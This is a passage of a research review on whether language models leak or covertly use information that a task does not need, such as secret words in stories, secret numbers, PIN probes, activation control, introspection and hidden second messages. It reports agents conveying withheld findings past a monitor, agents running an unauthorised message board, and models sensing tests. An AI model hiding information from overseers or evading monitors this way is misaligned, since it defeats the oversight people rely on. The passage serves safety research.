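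They also examined only the first token. *The First to Know*, an earlier study of vision-language models, found that the first token's logits show whether a question is unanswerable or deceptive, and that this information gradually fades from the logits of later tokens. Information about a sphere's colour might fade in the same way during a longer answer.

### A secret word in a story

Most readers don't have the access needed to detect a leak in a model's logits. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, looked for leaks in the text itself. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the secret word, but many were plainly about it. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When it was "violin", Claude Sonnet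 4.6 described a woman who finds a stringed instrument and draws a bow across it.

Holtzman and West used a two-choice test to measure subtler traces. Suppose a model writes one story with the secret word "violin" and another with the secret word "copper". A second model, or another copy of the same one, is shown both stories and has to pick the one that goes with "violin". If the stories contain no trace of the secrets, it will be right half the time. The 15 secret words give 105 pairs of stories. They presented each pair in both orders and asked about both words, making 420 comparisons per model. Using both orders mattered because some guessers favoured a position. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, chose the first story 76 per cent of the time when it was shown the pairs in only one order.

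They repeated the test with a stronger instruction that told the model to avoid any themes, imagery or word choices associated with the secret. They also gave a guesser up to 20 rounds to name the exact word.

| Model | Correct choices when told not to reveal the word | Correct choices when told to avoid all associations | Exact word found, out of 30 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 |
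| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 |

The stronger instruction reversed the leak in most models. A score of 25 per cent means the guesser chose the wrong story three times out of four, so someone who knew about the instruction could make the opposite choice and be right 75 per cent of the time. The leak reversed because the models wrote about something conspicuously far from the secret. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at more than ninety. When Sonnet had to hide a word such as "copper" or "entropy", it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse. When the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead.

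The stronger instruction did make the word harder to name. Across the seven models, the guesser found the exact word in 45 of 210 attempts under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. Ruling out a particular subject, such as lighthouses, is much easier than guessing what a story about a waiting room leaves out. Telling the guesser to look for conspicuous absences raised its score to 60 per cent for Opus and 70 per cent for Grok, but the score stayed below 50 per cent for the other four models that Holtzman and West tested this way.

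Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak, but the evidence for Gemini and GPT-5.4 is weak under the ordinary instruction. Each model's 420 comparisons come from only 15 stories, so they are not independent, and a score of 45 per cent could easily be luck. When other models read GPT-5.4's stories, Opus chose correctly 43 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 50 per cent. The results for the four leakiest models are much harder to explain by chance. They also do not depend on a model recognising its own habits, since Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87 per cent of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did.

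Leakage rose with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion model reached 84 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 59 per cent at 4 billion parameters to between 83 and 84 per cent at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend more closely to the prompt and write more varied text. But by default each model guessed from its own stories, so the smaller models may have been worse at guessing.

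Leakage also depended on the kind of text. Short jokes leaked nothing, with scores between 46 and 55 per cent. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the joke revealed little about which word it had been given. Jokes with a long build-up leaked in several models. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 leaked clearly, at 71 per cent, apparently through its choice of topic. For example, it wrote about live music when the word was "violin". The choice of secrets mattered too. With randomly chosen nouns such as "gear" and "panel", the four leakiest models scored between 60 and 70 per cent.

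In a final experiment, Holtzman and West gave the model a decoy, a second word to focus on instead of the secret. With Llama 4, the guesser's score fell to 51 per cent for the real secret and was 71 per cent for the decoy. The decoy worked partially with DeepSeek and Opus and failed with Sonnet. In 75 trials, a guesser found the secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both in the same story. Holtzman and West take this to suggest that the model writes towards one concept at a time. That may be right, but even if finding one word had no bearing on finding the other, we would expect the guesser to find both in only one or two of the 75 trials.

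### Numbers that a model avoids

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) used secret numbers instead of words and described the problem as a game between a challenger and an observer. The challenger picks a secret at random and puts it in the model's context. The observer sends the model ordinary requests, sees only the text of its replies, and then guesses some fact about the secret, such as its first digit. The observer may test the same public model beforehand with other secrets to learn how its replies vary with them. If the replies do not depend on the secret, the observer can do no better than chance.

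The researchers played this game with eight proprietary models in April 2026. Each model had instructions to keep the number private and refused to reveal it when asked directly. But the researchers recovered every two-digit secret in their test from Claude Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies to harmless requests. They recovered 82 per cent of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44 per cent from Gemini, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000 times. With eight-digit secrets, they got 41 per cent of the individual digits right for Gemini, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

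Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked little. Their replies revealed some information about one-digit and two-digit secrets, but the researchers never did better than chance on secrets with four or more digits. More data did not help with two-digit secrets, which suggests that the replies contained little information about them.

These figures are for the most successful combination of request and decoder (a model trained to infer the secret from the replies). For Opus, the 82 per cent also required requests that built on earlier replies. With fixed requests, the figure was 44 per cent. The perfect scores for two-digit secrets don't show that the decoder can infer new secrets, because every test value also appeared in its training data. Only 5 of the 98 four-digit test values appeared there, so in that case the decoder must have learned a pattern that carries over to new secrets.

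Most of the leakage came from requests for random numbers. Recipes, quizzes and short creative paragraphs revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. But a separate test showed that a secret number can affect more than the numbers a model writes. It used 178 real user requests, a one-digit secret and different decoders. After removing every digit from the replies, the researchers could still use a numerical summary of the sentences' meaning to identify the secret in 61 per cent of cases for Opus, compared with 10 per cent by chance. For GPT-5.4, the best clue was response length, which gave the right digit 41 per cent of the time.

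Fairoze and colleagues also tested the personal facts that an assistant stores about its user. They gave Opus some of these facts, asked it to do everyday writing tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from the output whether a given fact had been in the context. With false alarms limited to 2.4 per cent, the classifier detected 14 per cent of the facts that were present, while a judge that looked for explicit mentions detected 8 per cent. In one case, the classifier correctly detected from an email about productivity at work that the context mentioned two books about adoption, although the email did not refer to them. The test covered 15 facts from one user profile, so it shows that such leakage is possible but not how common it is.

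To explain the leakage of numbers, the researchers propose suppression, a model's tendency to avoid the value it has to protect. They measure it as

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret) / (how often it would by chance)

Suppose the secret is 42 and the model writes random two-digit numbers. By chance, 42 would make up one in 100 of them. If it makes up one in 400, it appears at a quarter of the chance rate, so suppression is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. If it never appears, suppression is 1. Someone who collects enough of these numbers will notice that 42 is missing, which gives the secret away.

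Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean the models are in the same order on both measures). Nearly all of this correlation comes from the gap between leaky and resistant models, so suppression may explain why a model leaks but not how much. Among three leaky models alone, Fairoze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50, which is no evidence of a relationship with so few models. Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 even though it suppressed its secret slightly less (0.63 against 0.69).

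An experiment that put a protected two-digit number in the context alongside other two-digit numbers gives more direct support. The researchers recovered the protected number from Opus 38 per cent of the time, while their guesses matched any one of the other numbers less than 1 per cent of the time, about as often as chance. Opus also wrote the protected number 2 to 11 times less often than the others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it. The suppression account predicts this difference between the protected number and the others.

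The same experiment offers some support for the harmless view, since the numbers not marked as secret did not show up in the guesses. But the researchers had trained the decoder to find the protected number. A decoder trained to find one of the other numbers might have had some success.

### From the activations to the text

Holtzman and West, like Fairoze and colleagues, observed only the text the models wrote. Their experiments show that the secret affected the text, because the text varied with the secret while the instructions and the request stayed the same. This influence has to pass through the activations, but the experiments cannot show which activations carry the secret or what form it takes there. Holtzman and West propose that a model must attend to a word to avoid it, and that this lets the word influence its choices. This remains a hypothesis because they did not observe the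 model's internal processes.

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied both text and activations in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*. They put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked for ten random even numbers. An observer with a copy of the model could tell from a single list which of four PINs was present, or that none was, with 77 per cent accuracy, against 20 per cent by chance. Accuracy stayed above 73 per cent after the researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN or a number close to it. With about 20 such lists per PIN, they picked the exact PIN from 10,000 possibilities in 24 of 50 cases, and the correct PIN was among their top five guesses in 36 of the 50.

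The PIN was also easy to read from the activations. Just before the model wrote its first number, a probe identified the PIN's first digit 98 per cent of the time, and the best probes for the four digits averaged about 80 per cent accuracy. The same model therefore encoded the PIN in its activations and expressed it in its outputs.

To test whether the model used what it encoded, Bhardwaj and colleagues made a steering vector from its activations with and without a PIN, then added it when no PIN was present. They also removed the same direction when a PIN was present. Across many combinations of PIN, layer and strength, the average effect was close to zero. In the largest effects, adding the vector made the output look as if it came from a model with that PIN, raising detection by 80 percentage points, and removing the direction lowered detection by 50 points. Some directions in the activations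 can therefore influence the leak, but the experiment doesn't establish that they normally cause it.

### Whether secrecy instructions cause the leak

These experiments may overstate how much ordinary surplus information leaks, because telling a model to avoid a secret word could itself make the word more prominent. People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, and something similar may happen in language models. A protected secret is also not entirely surplus, because a model needs to know which word to avoid.

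Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found evidence of such a rebound in language models. It began immediately after an instruction not to mention something and grew stronger when longer or related text followed. They traced it partly to a few middle-layer attention heads that amplify the forbidden words. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) offers a similar interpretation of its own results. A model told not to reveal an answer probably has to keep checking its text against that answer, and the checking pulls the text towards the answer.

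Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found a weaker version of the effect. They had Llama-3.1-8B describe scenes such as an Arctic landscape, sometimes with no further instruction, sometimes with a request to include a white bear, and sometimes with a request not to mention one. Probes could read the concept from the activations much better when the model was told not to mention it than when the concept was absent from the prompt, but less well than when the model was told to include it. The model's descriptions never named the forbidden concept, but they shifted slightly towards it. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so they could not say whether the information the probes read caused the shift.

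For stories, Holtzman and West's own comparison largely rules out the secrecy instruction as the cause of the leak. When they told the model only "Your word is 'X'", without asking it to keep the word secret, the guesser chose correctly between 97 and 100 per cent of the time for four of the five models. Asking for secrecy lowered those four scores, while the fifth model, Opus, scored 78 per cent either way. The leak therefore starts with the word being in the prompt, and the secrecy instruction usually reduces it. However, calling something "your word" just before asking for a story comes close to asking the model to use it, so this comparison does not show whether a word would leak if the prompt included it without singling it out.

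The results for numbers conflict. Fairoze and colleagues tried five ways of asking for confidentiality. They recovered 64 per cent of the digits from Opus under a long formal policy, 43 per cent under their standard wording and 5 per cent under a short instruction to keep the secret private. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under all five. They had trained the decoder only on the standard wording, which may explain some of the drop under the short instruction but cannot explain the rise under the formal policy.

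Bhardwaj and colleagues found the opposite. Their observer identified the right condition 79 per cent of the time under the standard instruction, 60 per cent when they told the model not to let the password affect its numbers, and 50 per cent when they told it to act as if there were no password. Warning the model that someone would check its output for leaks lowered the figure to 44 per cent, still more than twice chance. The results may differ because the other study's formal policy forbids the model to reveal the value in any form, which encourages avoidance, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues told the model in at least two of their instructions to write as though the value had no influence. The two groups also tested different models, so this explanation is a guess.

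Making the secret less prominent also greatly reduced leakage in two of three models. When Fairoze and colleagues moved the protected number from an explicit announcement to one line of a memory file, and surrounded it with other numbers, recovery fell from 38 to 3 per cent for Opus and from 49 to 1 per cent for GPT-5.4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it stayed at about 60 per cent.

Chen and colleagues measured semantic leakage, and the Apple researchers recovered information from logits, in models that had not been told to hide koalas or the colour of a sphere. Surplus information can therefore leak without being a secret, but the most striking recoveries, of whole numbers and exact words, involve information that was singled out in the prompt.

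### What an observer needs

All these leaks require an output that can vary. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers between 1 and 10, the model wrote nearly the same list whatever the PIN was, and detection fell to chance. The repeated joke about atoms had the same effect. A request with one correct answer leaves little room for a secret to influence the text, although the logits behind that answer may still contain a good deal of information about the secret.

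A single output also usually reveals little. If the guesser chooses correctly between two words 79 per cent of the time, the story provides about a quarter of a bit on average, whereas identifying one word out of 15 takes almost four. Some stories do give the word away completely, as the 14 exact guesses for Opus show. In a preliminary test with lists of numbers, Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered none of the 12 PINs from one to three lists, but half of them from 20. An observer also needs to know the model. The researchers did clearly worse when they interpreted Qwen's lists with two other small models than with Qwen itself.

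Most users will never meet an observer with this much access and patience, but a supervisor who reads transcripts could easily miss this kind of leak. Only about 2 per cent of the lists of even numbers that Bhardwaj and colleagues collected contained the PIN itself, so a person or program looking for explicit mentions would pass nearly all of them. Companies that put confidential instructions in a model's context also can't assume that the model keeps those instructions private just because it refuses direct questions about them.

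The evidence on newer models is thin. The proprietary models in the story and number experiments date from spring 2026 or earlier, and the study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, published in November, used small open models. Some results suggest that leakage may grow as models improve. Larger models leaked more in the story experiments, and Fairoze and colleagues found that leakage rose with further training in OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model available at several stages of training. If nothing leaked, an observer would have 6.64 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit secret. The observer's uncertainty was 2.91 bits before the model had any training as an assistant and 1.37 bits at the end. Much of the leakage was present before the model had learned to follow confidentiality instructions, which suggests that suppression does not fully explain it.

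Other results make it hard to predict how a new model will behave. GPT-5.4 wrote stories whose secret words other models could not work out, but when it had to keep a two-digit number secret, Fairoze and colleagues recovered 99.5 per cent of the digits.

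## The case that models could use surplus information deliberately

The leaks in the stories and lists of numbers served no evident purpose. On the third view, a model could also use surplus information deliberately. It would have to place content in its activations that the current text doesn't require, and keep that content available while writing ordinary text. It would then have to read the content back and act on it, or deliver it to a receiver.

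"Deliberately" here describes a function and implies nothing about experience. A model uses the colour of a sphere deliberately if it keeps the colour in order to alert another model later, but not if it keeps it because it keeps most of what it sees. Researchers have mostly used separate experiments to test whether models can place information in their activations, hold it there, read it back and deliver it. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the content or asked for it.

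### Thinking about one thing while writing another

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model can place unrelated content in its activations on request. Lindsey prompted nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version, Lindsey told the models not to think about the word. The sentence was the same in both versions, so Lindsey looked for the difference in the activations.

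This required a direction representing aquariums. Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words. Lindsey then computed the cosine similarity between this concept vector and the residual stream at each token of the copied sentence. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity to vectors for other, unmentioned words served as a baseline.

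All nine models represented the word above the baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. Most also represented it slightly above the baseline when told not to, much as in the white-bear experiments. The representation spiked at particular tokens, with no obvious pattern. Incentives had about the same effect as instructions. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums produced a stronger representation than threatening punishment for it. But the difference between paired prompts was much smaller, or absent, when they only mentioned the word in passing, as in "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums".

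Older and less capable models generally showed a larger gap between "think" and "don't think". In the oldest ones, the word's representation was still above the baseline in the last layer, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to say the word. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, it faded to the baseline by the last layer and had effectively no influence on the next word. The newer pattern matters more for hidden influence because the concept doesn't show in the text but remains available to later tokens through the middle layers' entries in the KV cache.

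The effect also appears in models other than Claude. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* (2026) repeated the test on 14 open models, ranging from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, and found the effect in every one, with no clear trend by size. The two largest Qwen models showed the fading pattern most clearly. Even where the word stayed strong in the last layer, the Qwen and Gemma models were still very likely to copy the sentence correctly.

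Models can apparently hold the steps of a calculation in their activations while writing unrelated text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the activations with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the rest of "crookedly". This looks like a calculation in progress, although the model could also have done the calculation while reading the instruction and carried both numbers forward.

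The target almost never appeared in the lens without an instruction, but with one it appeared in a substantial fraction of trials, usually more often in larger models. Telling the model to ignore the concept lowered the rate, but not to zero. The models' control was also less precise than these examples suggest, because merely mentioning a concept could bring it into the lens almost as often as asking the model to focus on it.

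*Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of 25 open models, tested finer control. Most could strengthen a concept in their activations in rough proportion to a requested intensity from 1 to 4. Many could confine it to the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, but none could confine it to a requested layer. In a harder version, the models solved algebra problems while thinking about an unrelated concept, with no detectable loss of accuracy.

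The models' overall scores on the benchmark ranged from 0.06 to 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect control. The best was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest, and in five of seven model families the newest member scored lowest. This seems to conflict with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that larger Claude models do better, but the two studies used different measures. Gurnee and colleagues counted a word or number only when it ranked first in the lens, while the benchmark measured how far a concept rose above the model's own normal variation.

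### What the instruction explains

All of these results could occur without a model having any knowledge of its own activations. Lindsey's simplest explanation is that some attention heads attend to earlier text fairly indiscriminately and so copy some information about "aquariums" to every later token. An instruction to think about the word may then mark it as worth more attention, through a mechanism that developed for writing about requested topics. The replication on open models supports this explanation, because the effect also appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

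A commenter on the benchmark raised the related objection that a model told to think about bread at intensity 4 must keep track of that request, so its activations will represent both "bread" and "4" whether or not it is controlling anything. The researchers replied that a model that responds differently to such instructions has the ability they meant to measure. They see whether a model would use that ability spontaneously, in pursuit of some other goal, as closer to a question of propensity.

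*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested models without naming a target. Four open models wrote the same sentence 50 times and received a score after each attempt. They were told only to maximise the score, which was based on a probe that measured a property of their activations, such as how positive the sentiment was. One condition rewarded positive sentiment, another rewarded negative sentiment, and a third gave random scores. If a model could control its activations, they would drift in opposite directions under the first two conditions. In the sentiment test, activations at the middle layer drifted towards positive under all three.

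Across the other layers and datasets, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant differences, but these were small and inconsistent. Models can therefore raise a concept in their activations when the prompt names it, but there is little sign that they can find an unnamed direction by trial and error. This seriously limits a model's ability to manipulate a probe it has no information about. It matters less for storing content the model has chosen itself, because the model wouldn't have to discover that content.

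Even telling a model which concept to suppress may not be enough for it to defeat a probe. In the replication on open models, two Qwen models followed instructions to answer some questions wrongly and hide that they were doing so. Also telling them to suppress any sign of deception in their activations did not lower a deception probe's score.

### Keeping something that is not written down

In the thinking-word experiment, "aquariums" stays in the prompt, so the model can retrieve it through attention at each new token. A secret that the model chose itself would not appear in any text. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reproduces a game in which GPT-5.1 wrote that it had thought of a five-letter word and that the word contained no A. When the player asked for complete honesty, GPT-5.1 wrote that it had not chosen a word and could store one only in the conversation.

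GPT-5.1's answer is weak evidence about its activations, since models often describe their own inner workings incorrectly. But the game doesn't force a model to choose a word. The model can reject the letter A, accept E and stay consistent with at least one word until late in the game.

When a task does require a choice, a model can hold one at least briefly. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the soccer direction in the activations for the rugby direction, the model said it had thought of rugby. In similar tests across 14 categories, the swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time. Because the model names its choice almost at once, these tests don't show whether it could keep the choice through a page about something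 else.

The best evidence that models store unwritten content without special training comes from experiments with filler text. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" They inserted a row of dots, a counting sequence or the alphabet between the question and the answer. The filler contains no information about Mozart, yet it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such sums from 54 to about 72 per cent. Accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31 to 61 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 per cent for Kimi K2. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

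To test whether the answers depended on what the models had stored over the filler, Brauer and colleagues took two questions that added the same number to different facts. One might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and the other for the atomic number of tungsten plus 93 (167). They copied only the filler's KV cache entries from the second question's run into the first's. With 100 dots, the second question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. The entries for the dots therefore held information that the model used later.

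A model can also write the filler itself. After seeing examples and being told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 did so in 71 per cent of attempts. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29 to 46 per cent.

These models stored content in their activations, kept it there through meaningless text and read it back, although nobody had injected the content or trained them to do this. But the content was needed for the task, as Mozart's age at death was needed to calculate the sum. Brauer and colleagues could decode most such intermediate values from the activations. The experiment shows that models can use the KV cache to store intermediate results that don't appear in the text, but not that they store anything unrelated to the task there.

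### Reading back an earlier state

Lindsey found a sign that models refer back to their earlier activations without being told to. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey added the concept vector for "bread" to the activations over the original sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the forced reply had no such effect. The model's answer apparently depended partly on what its activations had contained before the reply.

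Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested such access more directly. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They wrote the first exchange in advance, so the model could not reveal anything in its own words. While computing the KV cache for that exchange, they added a steering vector for a concept such as "cats" to layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector and appended a message asking whether the model detected an injected thought. Finally, they supplied the words "The answer is" and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next token. The text was identical with and without the injection, and the steering had stopped, so only the cached keys and values could change these probabilities.

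At first, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a document to the first message that explained how the KV cache carries information forward and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one.

The injection might have made the model more likely to say yes in general. To check, the researchers asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the injection moved the answers by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by up to 8 points. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they moved more than answers to the question about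 injected thoughts. Random noise of the same size as the steering vector had almost no effect on answers to the question about injected thoughts. So the injection disturbs answers the model is unsure about, but this probably doesn't account for the whole rise of 39 points.

In a further test, the model had to identify which concept the researchers had injected. It saw a numbered list of concepts in shuffled order, nine of them included, and the researchers read the scores it gave to the digits. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Under the best of 24 prompts, the scores carried 1.66 bits about the injected concept, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely concepts. With the prompt from the yes-or-no test, the document raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Results varied widely by concept. Under the best prompt,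 the model identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

The 1.66 bits were measured at layer 62, and the model's answers contained less information. A sign of the injection first appeared at about layer 48. It peaked near layer 60, where the logit lens showed a probability of "yes" close to 100 per cent, and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Training as an assistant may cause this drop by teaching models to deny having such abilities, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test this.

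They repeated the experiment on two larger models, with mixed results. The table shows accuracy averaged over runs with and without an injection, so chance is 50 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 38% |

Llama performed worse with the document because it answered "yes" in 97 per cent of the runs without an injection. The document's argument was also not essential for the smaller Qwen model, which reached its highest accuracy, 84 per cent, when meaningless filler text replaced the document and the question was only whether some concept seemed particularly salient.

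Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept a point from critics of such experiments: finding a concept in later activations shows that the effects of steering persist, but not that the model recognises them. This distinction matters less for hidden influence than for introspection, because content that survives in the cache and changes a later answer has an influence whether or not the model recognises it. The distinction matters more for deliberate use, which would require the model to pick out the stored content when needed.

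Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of a model that do this picking out. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model which token it was. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right token on average 44 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. When nothing was injected, they answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of runs. The researchers had selected in advance the concepts that the models located most accurately, so the rates for ordinary concepts are probably lower. The models could not locate injected random directions of the same size.

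In each model, a set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, which Zou and colleagues call gate heads, influenced whether the model reported an injection. One or two router heads in a later layer helped determine which token it named. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their outputs from a run without an injection, the models tended to answer "none" even while the router heads supplied the location. When they redirected the router heads' attention to another token, the models most often named that token instead. So ordinary models already contain components that can retrieve information about their earlier activations, and the answer "none" doesn't show that the information is missing.

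### Delivering a message

A model that reads back its own activations can at most store hidden content for later, and that content can influence others only if it reaches a receiver. In a 2025 post on an online forum, Shirokov described an experiment in which the receiver was a second network with access to the activations. The prompt gave Llama-3.2-3B an easy topic, such as the Moon, and two equations to solve in secret. The researchers fine-tuned the model together with the second network, a small translator that turned the model's final activations over the ordinary text into a second text. After training, the model wrote a few sentences about the Moon while the translator, which was too simple to solve the equations itself, produced an almost correct step-by-step solution.

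One commenter objected that this was normal language model behaviour, not steganography. They said the model had solved a small problem in its activations, as models routinely do, and had passed no hidden message through the text. They added that even if the work had extended over several tokens, it would only have been another use of filler.

Further tests partly supported the objection. The researchers replaced activations in the fine-tuned model with those of the original model, one stretch of the prompt at a time. When they replaced everything in the equations except the final line break, the second message survived, but its numbers were garbled. Replacing only the line break destroyed the message. The model had therefore gathered the information for the second message before it wrote anything about the Moon, and copied it into its final activations as it wrote. Shirokov concluded that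 there was no hidden reasoning during the ordinary text, but still held that the activations behind one text can carry content for another. Shirokov also wrote that the secret circuit that earlier attempts had failed to produce, "if it exists, is not natural".

The translator experiment shows that activations have room for a second message, which was already likely because an activation is larger than a token. It offers little evidence that a model would send one on its own, because the researchers chose the message, built the receiver and trained the sender to work with that receiver.

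Most receivers see only text. Secrets can reach the text by accident, as in the stories that Holtzman and West collected, but those models had instructions to prevent this and no incentive to help a reader find the secret. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents such an incentive. One agent knew a confidential finding with four possible values, and the pair scored whenever the other agent acted on the right value. Instructions forbade the first agent to disclose the finding, and a monitor screened its messages.

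By the end of ten games, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents conveyed the finding with 98.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and the monitor approved every final message. The result depended on which model sent the messages. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 96 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Luna did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three of ten games, while the monitor rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages.

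This is the strongest evidence that models will pass on information they were told to withhold. Nobody gave the agents a code, but the scoring rewarded them for finding one. The researchers studied only the messages, so the results do not show what the agents' activations contained or whether the first agent planned its wording.

### Whether any model has done this unprompted

As of December 2026, there is no known published case of a model placing unrelated content in its activations, holding it through ordinary text, and then using or delivering it without being prompted, trained or rewarded to do so. Lindsey's prompts named the word to think about. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the concept. In the translator experiment, the second message came from training, as it does in models that researchers train to hide secrets in text. In the games between agents, the content and the incentive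 both came from the experiment.

The closest case in activations comes from safety tests. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens and found words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that the model's written text did not express. They also found "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When they removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had not shown before, so unwritten content that nobody had requested affected its behaviour. But whether a situation is real affects how one should act, so this content was not strictly surplus. The results also do not show that the model stored it for later or tried to send it to anyone.

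Some public descriptions go beyond what these experiments showed. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reported on a video in which Anthropic describes Claude as having an internal space where it can work out strategies that may be unrelated to its task. In the copying experiments, the unrelated concepts appeared because the model had been prompted for them, and they almost never appeared without such a prompt.

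In one unprompted case of covert delivery, cited by Dineen and colleagues, OpenAI agents working on separate tasks in 2026 turned shared infrastructure into an unauthorised message board. The case involved no hidden content in activations, and a supervisor who found the board could read the agents' messages to one another.

The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence against deliberate use than it may seem. Experimenters ask a model to think about something specific, such as aquariums, because they then know which direction in its activations to measure. If a model stored something without being asked, they would have to recognise it without knowing what to look for. Many of the experiments also used small open models or versions of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced.

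However, a model's ability to raise a concept on request is not evidence that it plans to use that ability. The activation-control benchmark tracked the open Olmo models through training and found that control grew mostly while they were learning to predict text, although nothing in that training aimed at it. Models would probably develop a habit of storing unrelated content only if training rewarded the results. Shirokov thought that reinforcement learning, or training models to reason in activations instead of words, might do this, and put the probability at "low, but not zero". A direct test would give a model a reason to remember something it is not allowed to write down, without telling it to think about anything, and then check whether its later behaviour depended on what it had stored.

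## Whether unrelated context changes a model's answers

Experiments that put unrelated text before a question show that task-irrelevant information can change what a model computes. Without such an effect, the model could not use this information deliberately. Unrelated text may make the answer less accurate or bias it in a particular direction, and if the bias is predictable, an outsider could use it to steer the model. The evidence is strong for lost accuracy and good for bias, but there is little direct evidence about steering.

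### From an irrelevant sentence to the answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, gave five open models simple questions with and without irrelevant text in front, and traced the text's effect through the layers. In their main example, the model has to continue "The capital of Germany is". Different openings change the logit for "Berlin" by different amounts:

| Text placed before the question | Change in the logit for "Berlin" |
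|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
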